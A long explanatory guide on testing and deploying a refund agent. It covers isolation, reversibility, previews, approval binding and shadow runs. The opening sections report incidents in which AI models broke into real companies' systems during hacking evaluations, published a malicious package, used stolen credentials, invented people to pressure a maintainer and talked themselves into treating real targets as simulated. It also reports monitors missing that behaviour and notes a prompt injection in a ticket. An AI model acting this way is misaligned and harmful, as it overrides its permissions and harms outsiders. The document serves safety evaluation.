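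Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, in three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
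- In one run, an internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's application instead.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had detected anything.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real system in all four runs and continued anyway. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then returned to the view that everything was simulated, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

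Anthropic warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence. Anthropic noted that the newest model was the one that stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but said it would need more tests to be confident.

### What later replays found

For an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so its original stop may have been luck and is much less reassuring than it first seemed. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, there would be a 57% chance that it was still going after 100 actions. If the decisions depend on one another, it might never stop.

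Anthropic also withdrew its July view, based on the models' statements that the internet was simulated, that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In about 1% of actions during the incident, the model's reasoning clearly included that judgement. Anthropic now describes recklessness and reasoning biased towards whatever lets the task continue.

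The same assessment disclosed a fourth incident, from January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to seven runs. The first search had missed this incident. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity.

To find out what would have stopped the models, the researchers edited the transcripts just before harmful steps and let the models continue:

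| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system in the tool output | It mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but went outside its sandbox about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
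| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, as the latest message | It stopped at once in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, almost always only reading |
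| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never acted |
| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline |

Hints that a system was real had little effect, while plain statements about the connection or about permission had much more. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. When asked during the attack, it usually answered that the company was real and that it had authorisation, so making its surroundings more obviously real could not correct its mistake about permission.

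The percentages are less certain than the differences between them. Another Claude model generated the tool replies in the longer replays, and language models graded the results. The replayed transcripts also contained the earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it.

Anthropic has so far investigated its own models in these incidents. It has engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks and with access to transcripts and staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to establish how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident and whether its training explains the behaviour. METR does not appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's incidents by early November 2026. Two other METR publications are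 easy to mistake for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own risk report. A METR report of 5 November covers how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* confirms that it is separate from the incident inquiry.

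### How real a test should be

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in late July 2026 after deliberately giving agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a capable human attacker would have this access and that the agents needed to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

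Giving an agent internet access during a test can show more of what it is able to do, because a sealed test can understate the abilities of a model that could find a tool or a password online. But access also puts strangers at risk, and the agent may misjudge which targets belong to the exercise. Practice networks commonly contain realistic companies, websites and staff, so, as Anthropic pointed out in July, a target's realism is not clear evidence that it lies outside the exercise. Training may make this worse. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and the company suspects that the models tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

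Sealed tests also may not show how a model would act on a real system, because the model can recognize the simulation. When Anthropic rebuilt the incidents as a full simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so those runs don't show how often they would have done the same to a real company.

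Still, much of the dispute seems to come from treating realistic content and real connections as the same thing. Realistic tickets, order histories and error messages endanger nobody while the network is closed. A refund agent needs tickets, orders and a payment system, and the open internet would add almost nothing to its test. A test of hacking ability loses more without internet access, although evaluators can copy some of the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI will run future evaluations without it.

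### What to tell the agent

Anthropic's prompts falsely told agents that they had no internet access, and this itself caused harm. An agent that has read this and then reaches a website can easily conclude that the website is fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the network block fails, which would make the claim false.

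The shop can be truthful about the agent's limits without mentioning the rollout stage. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The shop could write: "Issue refunds only for orders in this database and only with the refund tool. Contact no other system. If you can't finish a ticket, hand it to staff." Each sentence holds in the simulation and in live use, so the shop can keep the same prompt throughout the rollout, which also makes the results of different stages easier to compare.

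Instructions have limited effect, however. In Anthropic's replays, three turns of the model's own activity cut the effect of a reminder by more than half. In AISI's follow-up, Punto Informatico reports, plainly telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person outside the evaluation did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. A correct answer when asked is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do.

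Timing may explain some of the difference between these results. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident. A warning about real people, inserted into the model's notes before the attack, cut the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence of real developers raised that only to 5%. These findings support stating the limits before work begins. Repeating them alongside tool results might help too, but these experiments did not test that.

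An agent that is unsure whether its setting is real should act as if it is. Anthropic comes close to this principle in its September assessment, where it expects Claude to behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. It also objects to the inference that aggressive actions are fine in a simulation, since a model may be unable to tell whether it is in one. Hacking exercises complicate the principle because attacking something is the assignment. This problem doesn't arise in the shop, where a careless refund is a failure whether or not the setting is real. During its training, Mythos 5 once bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. The website was simulated, but a shop could not safely use an agent with that habit.

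### Setting up and checking the isolation

Neither the prompt nor the agent's judgement is dependable, so the shop needs barriers that don't rely on either. The steps below adapt Anthropic's guidance for evaluators to the refund agent.

1. Separate the keys and the data. The test machines hold no live payment key and no password to the live order database. Anthropic goes further and keeps even the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox. In the copy of the order database, the shop replaces customers' email addresses, because a message to a real address reaches a real person wherever it comes from.

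2. Block outgoing connections by default. Anthropic's standard setup for cyber tests permits only the connection to the model. The shop would add its stand-in for the payment system. If the payment company serves test and live accounts at the same address, a network block can't tell them apart, and the key is the only barrier left.

3. Check that forbidden requests fail. Before each test, an engineer tries to open an outside website, reach the live order database and send an email. The engineer does this from every machine the agent can use, including the stand-ins, because Anthropic's research model got online by routing its traffic through the practice targets. One permitted request should succeed as well; otherwise the failures may only mean that the network is down. Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for ways out first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second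 sandbox.

4. Check that the agent can finish the task or give up. The research model went looking elsewhere after its target machine had shut down on a 24-hour timer. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and also broke into a third party's machine. If an order is missing from the shop's database copy, the agent needs a working way to hand the ticket to staff.

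5. Review network records while the test runs. Anthropic tried one of its after-the-fact monitors, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which had persuaded it that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not. An alert for any destination outside the permitted list doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. It also has to be fast: AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had begun.

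6. Fix a stop rule in advance. If the agent tries to reach anything outside the list, the executor blocks the call, ends the run and alerts a person. If a request has got through, the shop stops every test that uses the same setup, since all four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's environments. Staff then withdraw any exposed keys, search the live payment account for refunds the test may have issued and tell the customers concerned. Testing resumes once somebody has found the open path, closed it and repeated the check in step 3.

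## Sorting actions by reversibility and previewing each one

Outside a sealed test environment, the harm from an agent's mistake depends largely on whether someone can undo it. Staff can remove a wrong tag from a ticket in seconds, but the shop may never recover the money from a wrong refund. It therefore makes sense to sort the agent's tools by how reversible their effects are, and to preview the risky calls before they run.

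### The classes

| Class | Test | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The call changes nothing outside the agent's working memory | Looking up an order |
| Idempotent | Making the same call twice leaves the same state as making it once | Setting a ticket's status to "closed" |
| Reversible | Somebody can restore the earlier state exactly | Adding an internal tag |
| Compensable | Nobody can restore the earlier state exactly, but a second action makes good the first | Refunding 10 dollars too little, then sending the other 10 |
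| Irreversible | No second action makes good the first at an acceptable cost | Refunding 10 dollars too much, or emailing the wrong customer |

The tests for the last three classes roughly follow *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change while they work. The paper uses "idempotent" for actions that only read, which will mislead readers who know the word from payment systems.

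Even in its usual sense, idempotence doesn't belong on the same scale as the other classes, which concern undoing an action rather than repeating it. Deleting a customer's account twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the account may still be unrecoverable. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) likewise argue in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that a single scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out much of the information an agent's software needs about a tool. The shop should give each tool one of the other four classes and note separately whether it is idempotent. The executor can use that note to check whether a retry after a timeout is safe.

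A refund is compensable if the agent paid too little and irreversible if it paid too much. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies each call by its most serious effect and puts any unrecognised call in the most severe class. Under the first rule, the shop should treat its refund tool as irreversible.

They also set strict conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its operator must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An audit log may meet only the first condition.

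### Where the classes mislead

A call that appears only to read data can still change something. Database queries that start with SELECT normally fetch data, but they can also call functions that write. In a review of tool ratings by Waghmare and Sufi, an AI assistant suggested that a browser's search tool was read-only, overlooking an option to write its output to a file.

A genuine read can also leak data, since the URL of a web request can carry information. If a ticket contains a hidden instruction to open a link that ends in another customer's home address, the agent gives away that home address by loading the page. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard against this. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the guard assigns the most severe class to every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

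They tested this guard on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the guard would have asked for approval at that action in all 29. A simpler rule that only separates reads from writes would have asked in 18. The guard would have asked in the other 11 only because it treats web pages as a possible leak. On 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The guard therefore adds few requests, but this test gives no evidence that a finer classification would spare staff many approvals.

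Some actions are reversible only for a limited time. A deleted record can be restored from a recycle bin until the bin is emptied. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly rates a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible and a payment as irreversible. A window only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the shop can recover deleted orders for three days but reviews the agent's work on Mondays, a deletion on Tuesday is irreversible in practice.

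Undoing an action can itself cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased what someone else had added since. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but could not resolve overlapping ones.

Compensation can fail as well. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, and withdrawing it doesn't undo what the supplier did. The shop would have this problem if its agent cancelled a replacement lamp that the warehouse had already shipped. They also describe an agent that refunds a payment after a timeout without knowing whether the payment went through. If it didn't, the agent refunds money that was never paid. The executor therefore has to find out whether an action succeeded before compensating for it.

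### Who declares the class

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP lets a tool's supplier attach hints about whether the tool is read-only, destructive or idempotent, and whether it interacts with an open-ended outside world. These hints are the supplier's own claims, and according to Waghmare and Sufi, the MCP specification treats them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

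*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 working servers and found that 58.8% had no hints. Where hints do exist, they are coarse. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and for 118 tools the result differed from their own label. For 20 tools, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the label required. But those labels are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The 118 differences therefore show how much room there is for judgement, but they don't measure how often suppliers are wrong.

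Suppliers can be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and advises developers not to trust tool descriptions by default. Even a correct hint has no effect unless a program acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) distinguishes servers that only mark a tool as destructive from servers that prompt the user first. It has a separate category for servers that prompt the user but go ahead if the user's software can't show the prompt.

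The shop should therefore write its own list and use the suppliers' hints only as a starting point. It knows things the suppliers can't, such as that closing a ticket sends the customer a survey. A refund agent probably has about a dozen tools, so the list should take an afternoon to write. Any tool missing from the list counts as irreversible. If the shop wants to put a tool in a less strict class when it is called with certain arguments, Waghmare and Sufi advise defining the safe arguments narrowly instead of listing the dangerous ones. "Status changes to 'waiting' are reversible" is a better rule than "all status changes except 'closed' are reversible", because the second rule would also treat any status added later as reversible.

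### Which actions may run before anyone confirms them

Engineers who want faster agents have also had to consider which actions can be undone. Agents spend much of their time waiting, so some runtimes predict the next call and run it before the model issues it, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the runtime discards the result. This works for a lookup, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

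Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, allows an operation to run early only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has no side effects.
- It is idempotent under a key, so that the corrected call overwrites the wrong one.
- Its effect waits behind a commit barrier, for example as a draft or in an outgoing queue, until the runtime has confirmed the guess.

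Everything else must wait, however much time an early start would save.

In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) don't accept idempotence as a reason to run a call early, because a wrong deletion is a loss even if repeating it changes nothing. Their position is closer to Fareed's than it looks, because Fareed's condition works only when the wrong call and the corrected call affect the same record, such as two versions of one draft reply. If the runtime guesses the wrong order, the correction goes to a different record and the first one stays damaged. A shop can easily confuse two orders, so the stricter view on idempotence suits it better. But Song and colleagues also let a call run early if somebody can compensate for it, and the shop shouldn't copy that, because compensation can fail.

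SPECMEM stores each user's past calls and draws its guesses from them. To test its safety rule, Song and colleagues simulated streams of 400 calls to 21 tools, 14 of which they had marked as unsafe to run early and 7 as safe. Each guess repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object. The table gives averages over five streams.

| Rule for running a guessed call early | Wrong irreversible executions | Early executions without irreversible harm |
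|---|---|---|
| Run every accepted guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run an unsafe tool only if confidence exceeds 0.7 | 40 | 244 |
| Never run a tool early if its declaration marks it unsafe | 0 | 214 |

"Confidence" here means the similarity between the new request and the stored one. It works poorly because requests that need different actions can look almost identical, such as a request to refund order 1187 and one to refund order 1178. In replays of benchmark queries, wrong guesses had similarities as high as 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33 to 60% of them.

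The zero in the last row follows from the rule itself, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because a rule that never runs unsafe tools early can't run them wrongly. The simulation does show that about 41 correct calls per stream had to wait as a result. The zero also assumes that every declaration is correct. If somebody had marked one of the 14 unsafe tools as safe, and the 124 errors were spread evenly over the tools, there would be about nine wrong executions per stream. Because suppliers' hints are patchy, this assumption is the weakest part of the method, which gives the shop another reason to keep its own list.

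### Four kinds of preview

Before an agent takes an irreversible action, the shop wants to preview the result. There are several ways to do this, and each misses different things.

| Preview | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The target system's own dry run | Wrong identifiers, missing permissions, violations of that system's rules | Effects in other systems; a valid refund that the customer doesn't deserve |
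| Execution on a copy | Errors that only appear when the action runs | Anything outside the copy, such as a bank or an inbox |
| A written plan | A misunderstood task, a forbidden step | Facts that the agent has wrong; steps that it later adds or skips |
| A model's prediction | Malformed calls, many implausible arguments | Hidden or fast-changing data |

A dry run is usually the most reliable of these, because the system that will perform the action also produces the preview. Trofimov and Novikov list dry runs, price quotes and holds that expire unless someone confirms them among the ways to prevent premature effects. They also find that MCP's hints can't fully express whether a tool has such features, so the shop has to read each supplier's documentation. It should then compare the data before and after a dry run to check that nothing changed.

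Dry runs can each be correct even when the actions together are a mistake. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a 1,500-euro travel budget that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it. By the time the agent notices the total, it can cancel the hotel but not the flight. In the shop, two agents could each preview a 25-dollar refund on the same 40-dollar order, so the preview should count pending refunds.

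Execution on a copy goes further, because the action actually runs. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. Its runtime runs guessed commands, before the agent asks for them, in a copy-on-write sandbox, which shares unchanged files with the original and stores only the differences. If the agent then asks for the same command and nothing relevant has changed, the runtime commits the result. Otherwise it discards the copy. The runtime blocks network messages from inside the copy, and it runs actions that it can't undo or trace only in their normal order. In a sample of 4,010 commit decisions, it never accepted a result that it should have rejected, and it caught all 20 planted faults. The shop could run actions on a copy of its order database this way, but it couldn't copy the customer's bank account.

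A written plan is the preview that takes the least effort to produce and is the easiest to read. It helps reveal when the agent has misunderstood the job, but a plan that reads well is weak evidence that the work will succeed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), a model graded plans for simulated household tasks, and the correlation between grade and success was never above 0.18.

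### Gecko

The remaining option is to let a language model predict what would happen. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that does this using only the tools' descriptions. An agent first tries the task in the simulator. Fixed rules and a helper model check the arguments of each call, a language model writes a plausible reply, and the simulator keeps a running summary of what the calls have changed. At the end, a judge model compares this summary with the user's request. If the attempt failed, the agent gets the reasons and tries again, up to three times in the main tests. The successful plan is then placed before the user's message to guide the agent that uses the real tools.

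The practice raised GPT-4o's score on BFCLv3, a large test of tool calling, from 76.93% to 84.62%, and GPT-5.5's from 75.63% to 81.11%. GPT-5.5 improved less on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which are closer to the shop's work. Its score there rose from 85.1% to 87.7%, or about three more tasks out of 114. Most of the benefit seems to come from the judge. On the BFCLv3 tasks with several turns, GPT-4o scored 61% without Gecko, 61.5% with Gecko but no judge, and 72% with both.

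However, Gecko isn't accurate enough to preview a refund for the person who has to approve it. It caught every argument with the wrong format but only 63 to 71% of those with the wrong meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol. The judge also passed one in eight failed attempts. EnvSimBench showed that models are also poor at predicting what a call will change.

Gecko's developers advise against using it for tools that depend on hidden or rapidly changing data. For those tools, they suggest sending lookups to the real system and having Gecko simulate only the writes. This setup would suit a refund agent well, letting it improve its proposals before anyone else sees them. The shop would still need a dry run, or its own calculation from the order data, to show what a refund will change.

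### When the preview is right and the execution is wrong

A preview that was correct when made can lead to a wrong result if the data change before the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote 66 tasks to test agents for it. They tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring the data for changes, and fusing tools to close the gap between check and use. Together, these measures lowered the share of executed runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. Browser agents have the same flaw, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

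The agent can also depart from its plan after someone has read it. Oota and colleagues had three models write a plan and then work through it step by step with the plan in view. The researchers counted a run as following the plan if every step they could check happened in the declared order. Depending on the model, 21.5 to 27.4% of runs followed the plan on household tasks, 12.1 to 25.4% on software repairs, and 28.2 to 44.6% and 42.2 to 67.9% on two sets of web tasks. (The paper's summary gives 22 to 45% for three of the four benchmarks, but its table includes lower figures.) The models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 36.5 to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4.8 to 21.4% of those with six or seven.

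These numbers are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed just as modestly with each other (a kappa of about 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many departures from the plan are probably sensible, since an agent that finds the drawer empty ought to look elsewhere. But the measure is too lenient for safety because it ignores extra actions between the planned steps. An agent that did everything on its list and also issued an unplanned refund would count as faithful.

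Oota and colleagues also tested executors, software that enforces a plan's structure instead of leaving the model to follow it. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 48% of runs when it was only shown the plan, and in 84% when an executor gave it the subgoals one at a time. Enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful, at least on tasks like these.

### Tying the approval to the preview

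If agents often depart from their plans, each approval should cover one call, as in EffectMatch, rather than whatever the agent does after its plan is approved. The executor stores the call's exact arguments, the version of the data that the preview used and an expiry time. Just before sending the request, it checks these against the current call, data and time. Any call without a matching approval goes back to being a proposal.

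Systems that run commands on copies already work much like this. Before a commit, Yu and colleagues check that the agent asked for exactly this action, that the data it read are still current, that the recorded result is intact, and that its effects can still apply. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, which requires the same tool, the same arguments and the same version of the whole file system.

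The shop faces the same choice about how much the version number should cover. If it covers the whole ticket, it changes every time the customer writes "any news?", and staff have to approve the same refund again. It could instead cover only what the preview relied on, here the amount paid, earlier refunds, any dispute and the delivery status. This saves work, but the shop has to get the list right. If it isn't sure, covering the whole ticket is the safer start.

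Suppose that at 10:00 the agent proposes a 40-dollar refund for a broken lamp from a 90-dollar order. The order record is at version 7. The preview finds no earlier refund and no dispute, and shows the refunded total going from 0 to 40 dollars. A staff member approves the refund at 10:20, and the approval expires at noon. At 10:40 the customer phones, and a colleague who hasn't seen the ticket refunds 30 dollars for the same lamp, which moves the order to version 8. At 10:45 the executor reaches the approved refund.

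An executor that checks only the limit would find 60 dollars left on the order and send the 40. The customer would receive 70 dollars for a 40-dollar lamp, even though the preview was correct at 10:00 and the approval hadn't expired. An executor that compares versions would stop, cancel the approval and make a new preview showing the 30 dollars already paid. The staff member would then approve a 10-dollar refund. This is a new request with a different amount, so it gets its own idempotency key.

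Suppose the colleague issues the 30 dollars directly in Stripe's web console, and the shop's database isn't updated until the evening. The order is still at version 7, so the comparison passes. But the preview relied on there being no earlier refund, and comparing versions of the order record can't detect one made in Stripe. Yu and colleagues' runtime records lookups that find nothing for this reason and repeats them before it commits. The shop's executor should likewise check Stripe for existing refunds on the payment at 10:45, even though the preview already did so at 10:00.

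Another refund could still start in the second or so between the last check and the payment. The executor can prevent this by locking the order, but the lock only works if staff refunds go through the same executor. If staff keep using the web console, two refunds can still go through, and the shop will find out only when it compares Stripe's record with the preview.

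## Running the agent on live work without letting it act

A preview can show what a refund would change, but not whether the customer should get it. The shop can check that before any of the agent's refunds go out by running the agent in shadow execution, with its writes blocked, and comparing its proposals with what staff decide on the same tickets. Hospitals have tested medical software this way for at least a decade. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, treat "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for the same thing.

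Shadow execution exposes the agent to whatever is new this week, such as a faulty batch of lamps or a scam that started on Monday, which a replay of old conversations would miss. In an A/B test, the new version serves some customers, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls A/B testing active and shadow mode passive. It recommends the passive test first where safety matters.

### Building a shadow run

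1. Copy each live input. When a ticket arrives, the ticket system sends it to staff and to the agent. The agent should have the same information that staff have at that moment, and nothing they add later.

2. Allow safe reads. The agent looks up orders and deliveries in the real systems through an account that can't write. Some lookups need care. If opening a message marks it as read, for example, staff may overlook it. The agent's lookups also add to the load on the shop's systems. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives request limits as one reason for keeping large-scale tests away from live tools, along with the risk of changing real customer data.

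3. Suppress the writes. The executor records every call that isn't on the list of safe reads and sends nothing. It should hold no live write key, so that a bug in this filter produces a failed request instead of a refund.

4. Return a stand-in reply, so that the agent can continue.

5. Store the decision before anyone knows what staff decided. GitHub recommends saving predictions when the agent makes them instead of reconstructing them from logs. Timing matters for the lookups too. If the agent starts after a staff member has paid the refund, it may find that refund in the order record and simply copy the decision.

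6. Compare the decisions once the ticket closes. GitHub also advises recording whether a person or a program made each later correction, because not every edit is trustworthy. If a rule closes tickets automatically after a week of silence, the closure doesn't mean that a staff member refused a refund.

In longer conversations, the customer answers the message that staff sent, not the agent's, just as in a replay. The shop therefore has to start a new run at each customer message, using the real conversation so far.

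*The Integrator Advantage* calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for introducing an agent. It expects shadow mode to expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. In the shop, for example, staff may routinely fix mistyped order numbers before looking up orders. Nobody would have thought to include that step in the agent's instructions, and the omission would show up within days as many failed lookups.

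### What to reply to a suppressed write

The simplest approach is to always send "refund succeeded" as the stand-in reply, but then the agent never has to deal with a refused payment. As in a simulation, the reply can also contradict a later lookup, here because the real order record still shows no refund. To prevent this, the executor can keep a list of the run's suppressed writes and add their effects to the results of later lookups.

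Simulators for customer-service agents face the same problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes one, Snowglobe, that keeps no database. A language model assigned to each conversation answers the tool calls. It uses some starting data and a description of how the tools relate to keep its replies consistent with earlier ones. Engineers therefore don't have to build a copy of every system, but the shop should still calculate refund totals in code, given the errors reported in EnvSimBench.

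Another option is to reuse real replies. *Firefly* (2026), a system for generating training data, searches its recorded tool calls for one that matches the agent's. In its evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were byte-for-byte copies of real ones. If no recorded call applies, Firefly returns an error instead of inventing a result. In shadow execution, ending the run would be cleaner, because an error can also mislead the agent. The agent might retry the refund, or apologise to the customer for a fault that doesn't exist.

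In the shop's case, the best reply may be "refund request recorded, waiting for review". If a person must approve each refund in the next stage of the rollout, the executor will give the same reply then, so the run stays realistic for that stage. But the shop won't learn how the agent behaves after a payment succeeds or fails, and would have to test that in its sandbox.

### How quickly a run departs from reality

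Each stand-in reply could differ from what the real system would have returned. If each is right with probability q, independently of the others, all the replies in a run with k suppressed writes are right with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.95 and k = 10, every reply is right in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

The damage grows over the course of the run:

| Point in the run | Stand-in replies so far | Probability that all were right |
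|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes its first write | 0 | 100% |
| Second write | 1 | 95% |
| Third write | 2 | 90% |
| Fifth write | 4 | 81% |
| Tenth write | 9 | 63% |
| After the reply to the tenth write | 10 | 60% |

To keep 90% of ten-write runs true to life, each reply would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Ten writes would be a lot for a refund agent. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), 68% of the deployed agents studied ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and presumably many of those steps were lookups. A refund ticket might need three writes, to refund the customer, message them and close the ticket. If each reply is 95% likely to be right, all three are right in 86% of runs. If all 500 weekly refund runs had three writes, about 71 would contain at least one false reply.

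The assumption that errors are independent is rough. If the executor gets every reply wrong for bank transfers and every reply right for cards, the errors fall in the same few runs, and more than 60% of runs stay realistic. But a false reply can also lead the agent to do something unusual, for which the executor has no good reply either, and this causes more errors. The shop can measure part of this by comparing Stripe's actual reply with the stand-in whenever staff attempt the same refund that the agent proposed.

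The most reliable evidence from a run is everything up to and including the first suppressed write. Until then, the agent has worked only from real data, so the write it proposes, such as a refund, is the one it would have sent in live use. If it proposes several writes at once, before getting any reply, the same is true of all of them. Later steps depend on the stand-in reply, so they show only what the agent would do if that reply were true.

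For this reason, the shop should calculate its error rates from these first proposals. It can still search the later steps for faults. If the agent reads "refund succeeded" and then pays the same refund again, the shop needs to fix that even though the reply was invented. But if the agent behaves well after an invented reply, the shop has learned little about how the agent would respond to a real one.

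### The outcome of an action nobody took

Shadow execution works best for predictions. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at GOSH, a children's hospital, ran a model on 1,052 admissions over the first half of 2024. At admission, the model predicted how long each patient would stay. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later scored them against the actual stays. They could do this because every patient has a length of stay, whether or not anyone predicts it.

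If the agent proposes a refund and staff refuse it, the shop sees how the customer reacts to the refusal but never learns whether the refund would have kept a loyal customer or rewarded a fraudster. When the agent and staff choose the same refund, its result can be used to score both. Outcomes are therefore missing mostly where the agent and staff disagree, and those are the cases that would show whether the agent does better or worse than staff.

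More shadow data doesn't solve this, because each new disagreement also lacks the outcome of the agent's proposed action. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *AI as an intervention* that accuracy scores can't show whether acting on a medical model's output improves patients' health, because that is a question about cause and effect. They recommend estimating such effects from past records, but note that the assumptions behind these methods may not hold in practice.

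### Staff decisions as a yardstick

Suppose that in one shadow week the decisions on the shop's 2,000 tickets come out like this:

| | Staff refund | Staff don't refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a refund | 440 | 60 |
| Agent proposes none | 40 | 1,460 |

The agent agrees with staff on 1,900 tickets, or 95%, but a program that never refunds anything would agree on 76%, because most tickets don't call for a refund. The 60 refunds that only the agent would have made are more informative than the agreement rate. They are 12% of its proposals and would cost about 2,400 dollars a week. The table also doesn't show refund amounts, so the shop should separately count the cases in which both would refund but the agent would pay more.

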